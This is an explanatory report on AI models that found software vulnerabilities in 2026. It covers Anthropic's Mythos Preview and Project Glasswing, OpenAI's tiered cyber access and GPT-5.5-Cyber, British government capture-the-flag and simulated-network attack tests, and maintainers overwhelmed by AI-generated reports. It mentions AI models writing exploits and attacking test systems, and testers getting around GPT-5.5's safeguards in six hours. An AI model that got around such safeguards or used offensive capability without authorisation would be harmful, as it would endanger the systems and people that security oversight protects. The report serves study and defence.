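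A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) shows much higher agreement. For 1,868 findings from Mythos Preview and other Claude models up to 2 November, the firms' ratings matched Claude's exactly in 88.0% of cases and were within one level in 97.9%. Of the findings that Claude had rated high or critical, the firms kept 96% in those two levels. The gap between 62% and 96% most likely exists because the dashboard's comparison leaves out most of what the firms reviewed. They had reviewed 6,376 findings by then, but the comparison covers only those on Anthropic's disclosure ledger, a list of flaws that the company has reported or plans to report. False alarms and many minor flaws would never have reached the ledger. The April percentages are almost identical to the dashboard's, so the 198 reports may well have come from a similarly filtered group.

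The claim of thousands holds even if only 62.4% of the 6,202 findings were serious, since open-source software alone would then have nearly 3,900 such flaws. That number is also an extrapolation, because reviewers had not yet looked at 4,450 of the findings. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* counts findings of every severity and reports that nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed 21,119 of the 23,019. But by May, reviewers had individually confirmed 1,094 serious flaws, more than twice the number Anthropic had announced for Opus 4.6 in February.

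The claim about critical flaws was weaker. On the dashboard, the firms upheld only 170 of Claude's 302 "critical" ratings (56%) and lowered most of the others to "high". Anthropic explains that the firms consider each project's own severity rules, which Claude does not see.

### Outside doubts and the replies

Ten days after the launch, the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author David Lie compared the published examples to a "highlight reel" and asked how often the model had flagged sound code (*Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier on Security, 2026). Researchers had found that similar models caught nearly every real bug but also reported convincing flaws in code that had already been fixed. If Mythos Preview did the same, skilled people would still have to sort its output. The May review partly answers the question, as it found that roughly one in ten of the top-rated findings were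 false. The false-positive rate among unreviewed findings is still unknown.

Schneier and Lie also doubted that the model was far ahead of others. Aisle, a security company, had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone could use. However, Aisle started from flaws that Anthropic had already described, and recognising a known flaw is easier than finding an unknown one in a large project. Its result still makes it more likely that attackers could do some of this work without Mythos Preview. *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* makes a related objection, that Anthropic had said nearly the same about Opus 4.6 and the 500 flaws it found. The objection is largely right about finding flaws, but the larger change was in writing exploits, which Opus 4.6 could hardly do.

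The most detailed outside test was a scan of curl's 178,000 lines of code. Curl's lead developer, Stenberg, wrote on his blog, daniel.haxx.se (2026), that someone with access to the model had run the scan for him. The report of 6 May listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty lesser bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing", and that the model might be slightly better than earlier tools but not by enough to matter.

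curl was an unusually hard place to find anything new. Other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes there in the previous eight to ten months. The scan also differed from Anthropic's method in a way that probably produced more false alarms. According to its own notes, the model rechecked each finding by reading the source code again, and they don't mention running curl to see whether the flaw was real. Elsewhere the results were much better. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, compared with 22 from Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the rate of false alarms better than that of human testers. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, by a writer who tests systems by attacking them with permission, calls the curl result "real but not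 decisive" for this reason.

Stenberg agreed with Anthropic more broadly, writing that AI tools in general now find flaws significantly better than any traditional code analyser, and that any project that has not used them will probably find a huge number of problems when it does. His assessment supports the worry behind the announcement, even if Mythos Preview was less exceptional than Anthropic suggested.

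### What the hashes could prove

On 7 April, Anthropic published 15 hashes of reports and exploits that it was keeping secret, so that sceptics could check some of its claims later. The documents included two exploits for web browsers and a way past a smartphone's lock screen. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a document. Any change to the document changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly work out the document from its hash or produce a different document that matches it. Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. In mid-July, the post still showed only the hashes, but the limit had not yet passed for reports sent in April.

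Anthropic later built the disclosure ledger on the same principle. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that once a flaw's disclosure period ends, anyone can download the report, calculate its hash and compare it with the published one. A match proves that Anthropic hasn't changed the report since publishing the hash, but not that the flaw is real or that Claude found it on the date given, which comes from Anthropic's own records.

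Patches and advisories from the software's developers are better evidence, and by November there were many. The dashboard linked Claude's reports to published flaws in Linux, FreeBSD, the database PostgreSQL and the encryption library OpenSSL, among others. One critical flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices, would have let an attacker host a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), thanked Anthropic for reporting a flaw in Firecracker, AWS's software for running virtual machines. That flaw resembles one that Carlini and colleagues described in April without naming the product, but nothing published connects it to the April hash.

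In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, a review for the security company VulnCheck, found that the ledger listed only 27 fixed flaws and that ten others were overdue for publication. For several flaws, the patch was older than Anthropic's report, so somebody else may have found them first. The ledger also left out a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, even though it was one of the best-known examples from the launch. FreeBSD's advisory credited "Claude" without naming a model, and flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* asked whether the older Opus 4.6 had found the flaw. According to an update to that post, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic then confirmed that Mythos Preview had found it. By November, Anthropic had added the flaw to its dashboard.

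### Project Glasswing

Anthropic expected such models to eventually help defenders more than attackers, as fuzzers had. But Carlini and colleagues warned that attackers could gain the advantage in the short term if AI companies were careless about releases. Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start before other companies built similar models.

Anthropic launched the project with 11 outside partners. Four were large technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services), two were chip makers (NVIDIA and Broadcom), and three sold security or networking products (Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Cisco). The other two were the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. They could use it to search their own code and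 open-source projects for vulnerabilities, and test their systems by simulating attacks. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) they put into the model and $125 per million it produced.

It also gave $4 million to open-source groups, $2.5 million of it through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Maintainers could apply for access to the model. Stenberg signed a contract and waited for weeks but never got access, so he let someone else run the scan.

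In return, partners agreed to share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days and published one after 45. In the long term, it aimed to release models this capable to everyone, once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous output. It planned to try the safeguards first on a less capable Opus model.

Willison thought the restriction was a reasonable trade-off. He acknowledged that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to attract attention, but he found the risk credible because respected security professionals had recently raised similar alarms. Schneier and Lie accepted that Anthropic was trying to act responsibly but objected to the arrangement. They wrote that a private company was deciding alone which critical systems to defend first, and that people who had no say would suffer the consequences if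 it missed something in a hospital or a power grid.

Schneier and Lie also expected the model to do best on the popular software that is most common in its training data, which is largely what the partners make. It would probably do worse on medical devices, industrial controls and the software of regional banks. An attacker who knew one of those fields well could make up for the model's weakness, while the people who defend such systems had no access to the model. Schneier and Lie asked for access for outside researchers, independent audits and compulsory publication of overall error rates. On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would add about 150 organisations. The announcement followed several weeks of work with its partners, maintainers and the US government.

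In its April announcement, Anthropic said it was in "ongoing discussions" with US officials about the model's offensive and defensive capabilities, and it offered to help federal, state and local authorities with the security risks. It suggested that, in the medium term, an independent body bringing together companies and public agencies might be the best home for large projects of this kind. Gold Eagle, which the White House launched 14 weeks later, also joins the two sectors, but it is a government clearinghouse, not an independent body. The announcement does not show that officials took the idea from Anthropic.

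## April to July 2026: OpenAI's cyber models, Daybreak and other developers

OpenAI started a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and two months before Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. The pilot gave vetted security workers fuller use of OpenAI's models, with fewer refusals for people who proved their identity. OpenAI's safeguards had been hindering legitimate work because a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" can come from a maintainer or an attacker. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI also predicted that many developers would soon offer models with similar cyber abilities, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

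By the end of April, OpenAI had a publicly available model that scored about as well as Mythos Preview in British government tests. The security company Aisle had also used one of OpenAI's cheapest models to find new bugs in an operating system.

### From GPT-5.4-Cyber to Daybreak

On 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general-purpose GPT-5.4 model that it had trained to refuse fewer security tasks. The model could look for flaws in finished programs without their source code, which matters for commercial products such as the hospital's scan viewer.

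Two days later, in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), OpenAI named 17 companies that had signed up. Five of them (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks) were also launch partners in Glasswing. OpenAI had also given GPT-5.4-Cyber to the American and British governments' AI testing bodies.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5, its next general-purpose model, around 23 April. On 7 May it offered a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to people who protect critical infrastructure. It said the preview mainly refused fewer requests than GPT-5.5 and was not meant to be much more capable. On 11 May OpenAI put all of this under a new name, Daybreak. Engadget's *Daybreak is OpenAI's response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos* describes the launch as an answer to Anthropic, although the underlying access programme was already three months old.

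The full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 22 June and was more capable. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), it reproduced 85.6% of the known flaws in a benchmark called CyberGym, against 81.8% for GPT-5.5. The gap was wider on ExploitGym, which asks a model to turn known flaws into working exploits. There it scored 39.5%, against 25.95% for GPT-5.5. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that ExploitGym's developers think only 60–70% of its flaws allow such an exploit, so even a perfect model would fall well short of 100%.

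### Three levels of access

From May, the help a user got depended on which of three access levels OpenAI had approved. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels with a flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites, that React's developers had published in December 2025. If an ordinary user requests an exploit for the flaw, GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a script that checks which version of React is installed. For a user with Trusted Access, the same model writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, but won't run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber will run it against a live website, and in OpenAI's example it broke into a test server and read details of the system.

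OpenAI recommended the middle level for most defenders because it covers code review, triage, malware analysis and patch checking. It reserved GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission).

To join, individuals show a government ID and pass bank-style identity checks run by the company Persona. OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Organisations describe their security work and what they want the model for. From 1 June, OpenAI required individuals with access to the most permissive models to use phishing-resistant logins, because a thief could misuse an approved account. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* limits users to testing systems that they own or have explicit permission to test.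 Under the same rules, approval for the middle level does not include access to GPT-5.5-Cyber.

OpenAI says it wants clear, objective criteria so that it does not decide arbitrarily who gets access. But in *“Trusted Access for Cyber” Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user who had failed the verification check received a reply, apparently from support staff, saying that the company could not explain the result and did not allow retries or appeals.

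### Codex Security and its numbers

OpenAI also sold Codex Security, an agent for finding and fixing flaws, which it had launched as Aardvark. According to OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*, the agent first reads a project's code and writes a threat model, which describes where an attacker's input could enter, what the system trusts and where it is most exposed. For the invented image library, the threat model would record that image files may come from strangers. Developers can correct it, for instance by adding that hospitals use the library.

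Guided by the threat model, the agent then follows the same steps as Aardvark. It searches for flaws, tries to reproduce each one in an isolated environment and offers the developers a tested patch. To reproduce the flaw in the image library, it would build the doctored image file and check for the overflow. *Codex Security*, an OpenAI help page, says that reproducing flaws is meant to reduce false positives. The agent ranks flaws by the harm they would do in the system it is scanning. When a developer corrects a rating, the agent uses the correction to refine the threat model for later scans.

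OpenAI's published totals for the tool count different things. In March it reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings, not fixes, from 30 days of scanning customers' code. It said false positives had fallen by more than half during the trial, but did not give the rate.

On 14 April OpenAI announced that Codex Security had "contributed to over 3,000 critical and high fixed vulnerabilities" since its recent launch. OpenAI did not explain who had rated the flaws or what counted as contributing, so the tool may have discovered some of them and only helped to confirm or patch others. The figure is therefore not comparable to the 1,094 serious flaws that reviewers had individually confirmed for Anthropic by May.

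By 22 June the tool had scanned more than 30,000 codebases. People had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and OpenAI's software had classified over 500,000 as fixed. The 70,000 figure is safer to use, because a finding can also disappear when somebody deletes or rewrites the code around it, and OpenAI does not describe how its software distinguishes this from a fix. Both figures include findings of every severity, so neither shows how many serious ones were fixed.

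Named flaws are better evidence, because other people have examined them. By March, Codex Security's findings had led to 14 CVE numbers. In June, in *Patch the Planet* (2026), OpenAI listed results from its researchers and partners that resemble Anthropic's:

- a 23-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let an ordinary user take full control of the machine;
- 34 confirmed vulnerabilities in FreeBSD;
- more than ten exploitable flaws in Apple's Safari browser, after about a week's work;
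- five in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome, three of which its developers fixed within days of introducing them.

GPT-5.5-Cyber also flagged hundreds of possible flaws in Linux and automatically produced 24 exploits that would give a user of the machine more privileges than they should have.

Other people also found some of these flaws. OpenAI's March list includes a flaw in OpenSSL, CVE-2025-11187, that Aisle also says it discovered. In May, two days before the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin, Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw that GPT-5.5 had found. OpenAI says that this led contestants to withdraw five of the six Firefox entries. If that was the reason, several contestants had probably been relying on the same flaw. Anthropic and Project Zero later shortened their disclosure deadlines because they expected such overlaps to become common.

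### Patch the Planet

On 22 June OpenAI wrote that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to patching them. The same day, it announced Patch the Planet, a programme that pays security engineers to do much of the extra work for open-source maintainers. Most of the engineers came from the security firm Trail of Bits.

The engineers first ask a project's maintainers what help they want. They then search the code with Codex and GPT-5.5-Cyber, reproduce each finding, remove duplicates and correct the severity ratings before reporting anything. They write patches in the form the project prefers, and the maintainers decide what to accept. More than 30 projects had agreed to take part, including curl, Python and the Go programming language.

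In the first week, the engineers worked on 19 projects. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) counts 64 proposed code changes, including 37 patches that maintainers had already accepted, and 51 public reports, 19 of which had led to a fix. These figures understate the security work because they leave out private reports, but they also overstate it because the changes included new tests, ordinary features and a clearer confirmation message on Python's package site. OpenAI described the week's results as "hundreds of security issues", while Trail of Bits more cautiously wrote of hundreds of bugs.

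*GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) was the first of Trail of Bits' detailed field reports. The engineers gave the model one goal, which was to find remotely exploitable flaws in zlib, a compression library that experts have reviewed for decades. The model concluded that reading the code would be inefficient and built a fuzzing lab instead. It prepared several versions of the library, took starting inputs from existing tests, and wrote harnesses for about a dozen entry points. This took less than a day, and Trail of Bits estimated that one of its specialists would have needed two to three weeks.

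Another method, differential testing, feeds the same input to several programs that implement the same standard. If they respond differently, at least one of them may have a bug. The technique is old, but it requires code to connect each program to the test, which Codex wrote in days. The testing exposed several problems in cryptographic libraries.

Repairs could also be quick. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, wrote and merged eight fixes within hours of a private report. But the models needed supervision. Without guidance they rated everything critical, and false positives fell sharply only when a project had documented what it did and did not count as a vulnerability. Trail of Bits concluded that the work after discovery now takes the most resources.

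### The British tests

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 through the same exercises. Its capture-the-flag tasks are self-contained puzzles in which a model must break into a program or website to retrieve hidden text. Before April 2025, no model could solve any expert-level task. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI reported that Mythos Preview solved 73% of them. In AISI's 30 April comparison, Mythos Preview scored 68.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, a difference within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

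AISI also built two simulated networks. In "The Last Ones", the model starts with no passwords inside a company network of about 20 machines and has to complete 32 steps to reach a protected database. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on an industrial control system. In May, AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

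| Test | Mythos Preview, first version tested | Mythos Preview, newer version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level puzzles | 68.6% | – | 71.4% |
| "The Last Ones", completed attacks | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 in April, 3 of 10 in May |
| "Cooling Tower", completed attacks | none | 3 of 10 | none |

With only ten attempts per model, a difference between three successes and two is meaningless, and even six against three could be chance. AISI's networks were also easier targets than most real ones, because nobody was defending them and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Puzzles and simulated networks show little about how well a model finds unknown flaws in a million lines of real code, so the April results give little support to the title of Schneier's post about them, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026).

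The tests do show that both models had become too capable for AISI's tests to measure fully. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of the security tasks models could do reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, and both models were well above that trend. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, every time. GPT-5.5 did the same once AISI lifted a limit on how much text it could process.

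Epoch AI found a clearer difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 by combining about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing. On its index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Other comparisons disagreed partly because there were two versions of Mythos Preview. The earlier version was close to GPT-5.5, but Glasswing's partners had received the stronger one.

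Epoch AI could not establish how large the advance in finding flaws was. In May, high- and critical-severity CVEs at 21 notable organisations were 262% above their 2025 average, but Anthropic was also paying for a great deal of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

### Cheaper models and Google

Aisle's founder, Stanislav Fort, ran the tests in which cheaper models reproduced Anthropic's published examples. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he gave eight of them the function that contained FreeBSD's 17-year-old flaw. All eight found the overflow, including two small Google models, Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, worked out the whole sequence in the subtler OpenBSD flaw. Another open-weight model, Qwen3 32B, labelled the OpenBSD code safe.

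*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* objects that the models had received detailed context and hints. When Fort showed six of the models the repaired FreeBSD function three times each, five falsely reported a flaw at least once.

His second experiment, *System Over Model*, answers part of the objection about hints. Fort wrote a simple program that fed every file of the FreeBSD kernel, about 7.5 million lines, to GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time. The model wrote a briefing on each file, looked for flaws and then challenged its own findings. The scan took ten hours, and all the experiments together cost under $100. Hundreds of findings remained. Fort examined the top 30 to 40 more closely with coding assistants, and several were real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one and began fixing it, and the project's security team was still investigating another,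 a memory flaw about 26 years old.

Three open-weight models also found the 26-year-old flaw in most or all of their attempts when Fort gave them the file containing it. An attacker could run open-weight models, unlike GPT-5.4-nano, without any company watching, but would still have to choose the right file or scan all of them, and then sort through the false alarms. Fort, whose company sells a more elaborate system, expected his simple scanner to miss most of the 15 OpenSSL flaws that Aisle had reported.

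There was less evidence that Google had caught up with Mythos Preview in complete attacks. Google's Big Sleep agent had been finding real flaws since 2024. But according to Epoch AI's compilation, Mythos Preview scored 29.2% on a benchmark of complete simulated attacks, while Gemini 3 Pro, an older Google model, scored zero. Meta's Muse Spark also scored zero.

### Wide or narrow access

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start. It had estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a comparable model, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). GPT-5.5 came out about two weeks later. The estimate was badly wrong by AISI's first comparison but reasonable by Epoch AI's index. On that index, developers who kept to the earlier trend would match Mythos Preview's exploit writing around November 2026, though the date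 could fall anywhere from July 2026 to May 2027.

OpenAI argued that no company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Schneier and Lie had made much the same complaint about Glasswing. curl's experience supports this argument. Stenberg signed up for access to Mythos Preview but never got it, while curl was among the first projects in Patch the Planet. Wider access also reaches smaller organisations that would never be chosen for a list of 50. OpenAI pointed out that attackers were already experimenting with existing models.

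The drawback is that more depends on safeguards and identity checks. AISI's testers found a general way around GPT-5.5's public safeguards in six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

Fort sided with OpenAI, arguing that restricting the tools would leave maintainers less protected. His evidence partly supports Anthropic, though. The cheap models could recognise flaws and discuss how to exploit them, but none produced the method that Mythos Preview had used to deliver its FreeBSD exploit in 15 pieces. Fort also wrote that defenders need complete exploits much less often than they need discovery, triage and patches. Withholding the ability to write exploits would therefore hurt attackers more than defenders, if maintainers can get proof of a flaw another way.

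OpenAI's levels followed roughly this logic, so the two companies' policies differed less than their arguments did. Both kept their most permissive models for a limited group. They differed mainly in what they offered everyone else. OpenAI sold a guarded version of GPT-5.5 to the public and relaxed the safeguards for thousands of verified users. In late April the White House urged Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos Preview, citing national security, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Axios relayed. Meanwhile, OpenAI was helping federal agencies, states and allied governments join its programme.

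When Epoch AI published its comparison on 11 June, GPT-5.5 had been on sale for seven weeks without causing a catastrophe. That is weak evidence that Mythos Preview would have been safe to release, because GPT-5.5 was worse at writing exploits and the public had only the version with safeguards. Epoch AI expected that if abilities like Mythos Preview's became widely available, developers would have to patch flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

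## Spring 2026: more reports than maintainers could check and fix

Anthropic concluded a month before OpenAI that repair had become the bottleneck. Anthropic wrote in its progress report of 22 May 2026 that software security used to depend on how quickly people could find flaws, and now depended on how quickly they could check, report and patch them. Mythos Preview could find a flaw for a few hundred dollars, but people still had to confirm it, repair it and install the update.

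### From 23,019 possible flaws to 97 patches

In April, Carlini and colleagues said that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found. By 22 May, Anthropic had told maintainers about 1,596 flaws and knew of patches for 97. Those patches covered 6% of the reported flaws and 0.4% of the 23,019 possible flaws the model had found, so the share of its findings that had been patched was still below 1%. The November figures on Anthropic's dashboard also include findings from other Claude models.

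| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | about 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 |
| Patches as a share of reported flaws | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled in those five months. But the number of flaws that maintainers knew about and, as far as Anthropic could tell, had not patched tripled from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Maintainers had not replied to about 1,450 of the reports, and roughly 28,000 possible flaws were still waiting for a first outside review.

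Maintainers had patched a somewhat larger share of the serious flaws. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 that it classed as high or critical, and maintainers had patched 75 of them (14%). Anthropic put the average repair time at two weeks, presumably counting only finished repairs. It had not yet reported another 827 confirmed flaws of this kind, partly because reviewers reproduce each flaw, look for an existing fix and write a detailed report. Some maintainers had also asked the company to send reports more slowly.

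Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: it was still early in its 90-day disclosure period, it was probably missing patches released without an advisory, and maintainers were overloaded. The November figures show that the first reason was not enough. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of the flaws reported by then would still have had no known patch more than five months later, though some reports were probably duplicates or false alarms.

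Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it odd that almost none of the flaws had a patch and suspected "something fishy" in the data. The low number fits what maintainers said independently, but Anthropic's records did have problems. About five months into the project, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 421 patched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard but 202 in its ledger. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Outside firms had agreed with Claude far more often, so a flaw that looked urgent to Anthropic and its reviewers could look routine to the person who had to fix it.

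Companies patched their own code much faster. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool that Anthropic sells to businesses, used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic said they were faster largely because they did not have to go through volunteers and coordinated disclosure. It did not say how severe the flaws were, so many may have been minor. Still, the comparison suggests writing the patches was not the main obstacle for open-source projects.

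### Fewer false reports, more real ones

By late spring, Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on security reports. In *The pressure*, on daniel.haxx.se, he wrote that curl was getting more than one a day, double the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. His wife had said for the first time that she was concerned about his working hours, and he was worried about his teammates. Halfway through the release cycle, the team had already confirmed twelve vulnerabilities, a record for the project.

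A year earlier he had been complaining about worthless reports. curl had paid rewards for real vulnerabilities since 2019, and for years the team confirmed more than 15% of the reports it received. In 2025 it confirmed fewer than 5%. Many of the rest were "AI slop", plausible but unchecked chatbot text, and some took a long time to disprove. curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive for sending such reports.

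By 22 April slop was no longer a problem, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), on daniel.haxx.se. Nearly every report still showed signs of AI use, but most were now very good, and the team was again confirming 15–16% of them as vulnerabilities. The higher volume and quality together multiplied the work. In 2025 the team confirmed fewer than five vulnerabilities per 100 reports. In the spring of 2026 about 200 reports arrived in the time 100 had taken the year before, and some 30 of them were real vulnerabilities.

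The team only has to disprove a false report. After confirming a real one, it still has to write a patch, find out which version introduced the flaw, prepare an advisory and discuss it all with the finder. Most of this work is required even for minor flaws, and nearly all of curl's were minor. The project had not published a high-severity flaw since October 2023.

The team that handles security reports for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, went through the same change. Willy Tarreau, a long-standing kernel maintainer, wrote in a comment republished by Willison (2026) on 3 April that the team was getting two or three reports a week about two years earlier. That rose to around ten a week over the following year, and the increase was all slop. Since January 2026, he wrote, the team had been getting five to ten a day, most of them correct, and had to bring in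 more maintainers. It also began to see duplicates every day, as different people found the same bug with similar tools.

Developers from 27 other projects, including Python, git and Firefox, told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. His poll was informal, and people with nothing unusual to report were less likely to answer. The Python Software Foundation had already warned about AI-generated reports by March, according to Techzine. At curl and the kernel, good reports were arriving in large numbers before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so publicly available models probably produced most of these early reports.

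In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that reports of bugs found with AI had made the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" (Slashdot, *Linus Torvalds*). He said people spent their time forwarding messages or explaining that a bug had been fixed weeks earlier. Under the kernel's new guidelines, according to Tom's Hardware, anyone who finds a bug with AI should treat it as already public and send it openly to the maintainer responsible, with a tested way to reproduce it.

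An open list lets people see what others have already reported, but it may also give attackers a working example before there is a patch. Torvalds argues that bugs found with AI are "pretty much by definition not secret". This is convincing when several researchers report the same bug on the same day, but less so when finding the bug took an unusual model or a large budget. The kernel's guidelines do not distinguish between these cases.

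### More CVE numbers, and flaws without one

The increase soon showed in the CVE list. The 21 organisations that Epoch AI tracks had more than 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity entries in June 2026 as in the busiest month before Anthropic's announcement. The count leaves out most small projects, and part of the increase may again be due to more searching. The curl project expected to pass 30 entries before the middle of the year and reach at least 60 by year-end, up from the total of about 50 that Stenberg had predicted in April.

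Every entry creates work for analysts at the National Vulnerability Database and for the security teams that must check whether it affects their systems. This surge came little more than a year after the CVE programme's funding had nearly run out.

Other flaws never get a CVE number. A model may find a flaw that remains only in old versions of a library, so the maintainers see nothing to announce. Chainguard, which supplies secured copies of open-source software, says in *Expanding Athena* that this is true of a large share of the flaws it handles. Nearly all scanning tools rely on CVE numbers, so a bank that still runs the old version gets no warning.

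### What removing duplicates can save

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that a clearinghouse could turn "AI noise into defensive signal". It would have to check reports before maintainers saw them, merge those describing the same flaw, and send fixes to everyone affected.

The invented image library can illustrate how much time each of these steps would save. Suppose five teams scan it in the same week with similar AI models, and each sends 12 reports. The 60 reports describe 20 distinct problems, of which 16 are real vulnerabilities. The library has one active maintainer, who can either check ten reports or fix two vulnerabilities a week. Reviewing someone else's good patch takes half as long as writing one.

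| What the maintainer receives | Weeks of checking | Weeks of fixing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 reports | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 20 reports, without duplicates | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 16 reports that others have confirmed | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 16 confirmed reports with patches | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Deduplication removes two-thirds of the checking but less than a third of the total work, because each flaw needs one patch however many teams report it. That can still be enough to meet a deadline. The maintainer would miss a 90-day limit (just under 13 weeks) if all 60 reports arrived, but meet it if only 20 did. Only the last arrangement meets the 30-day limit that Anthropic will apply to serious flaws from January 2027, with two days to spare. Even then, the maintainer will fall behind if the teams go on finding more than four real flaws a week.

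The saving also depends on how much the reports overlap. If the five teams had found 60 different problems, there would be nothing to merge. CERT/CC summarises studies of overlap from before these AI models. One found that 15 of 668 flaws in the Chrome browser (2%) had more than one independent finder, while another found a rate of 22% a year for Android. Tarreau and Torvalds describe far more duplication than these studies found, though neither gives a rate.

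Merging reports correctly is harder than the example suggests. One flaw can crash a program in several places, so two reports of it may look unrelated, and carelessly merging reports of different flaws can hide one of them. Even with a separate file for each agent, Anthropic found that many of the flaws it had reported to maintainers were duplicates of its other findings. Its total of reported flaws fell between October and November when it stopped counting the duplicates.

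In April, more than four in five reports to curl did not describe a vulnerability, even though the project was no longer receiving slop. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, told Cybersecurity Dive in August that the concern about validating reports was "probably a bit outdated", because organisations had become much better at recognising false ones. That may be true of companies with experienced security teams.

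### Lightwell, Athena and Akrites

Between late May and late June, companies and the Linux Foundation set up three shared services that supply patches as well as reports, as OpenAI's Patch the Planet does. The services differ mainly in who gets a fix first.

On 28 May, IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat announced Lightwell, a subscription service that provides fixes for open-source software. Their announcement cited Anthropic's estimate, published six days earlier, of nearly 3,900 serious flaws in such software. According to Red Hat, the companies committed $5 billion and more than 20,000 engineers. They began with a group of large financial firms that included Bank of America and Visa. Engineers and AI models write and test fixes for the versions subscribers already run, so a bank can fix a flaw without moving to a newer version that might break its other systems.

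When Lightwell launched commercially, Red Hat offered repaired copies of more than 6,500 packages. A higher tier lets customers report flaws confidentially and request a fix before the flaw becomes public, but at first only financial firms could join it. Lightwell also sends its fixes to the original projects, whose maintainers still have to review them.

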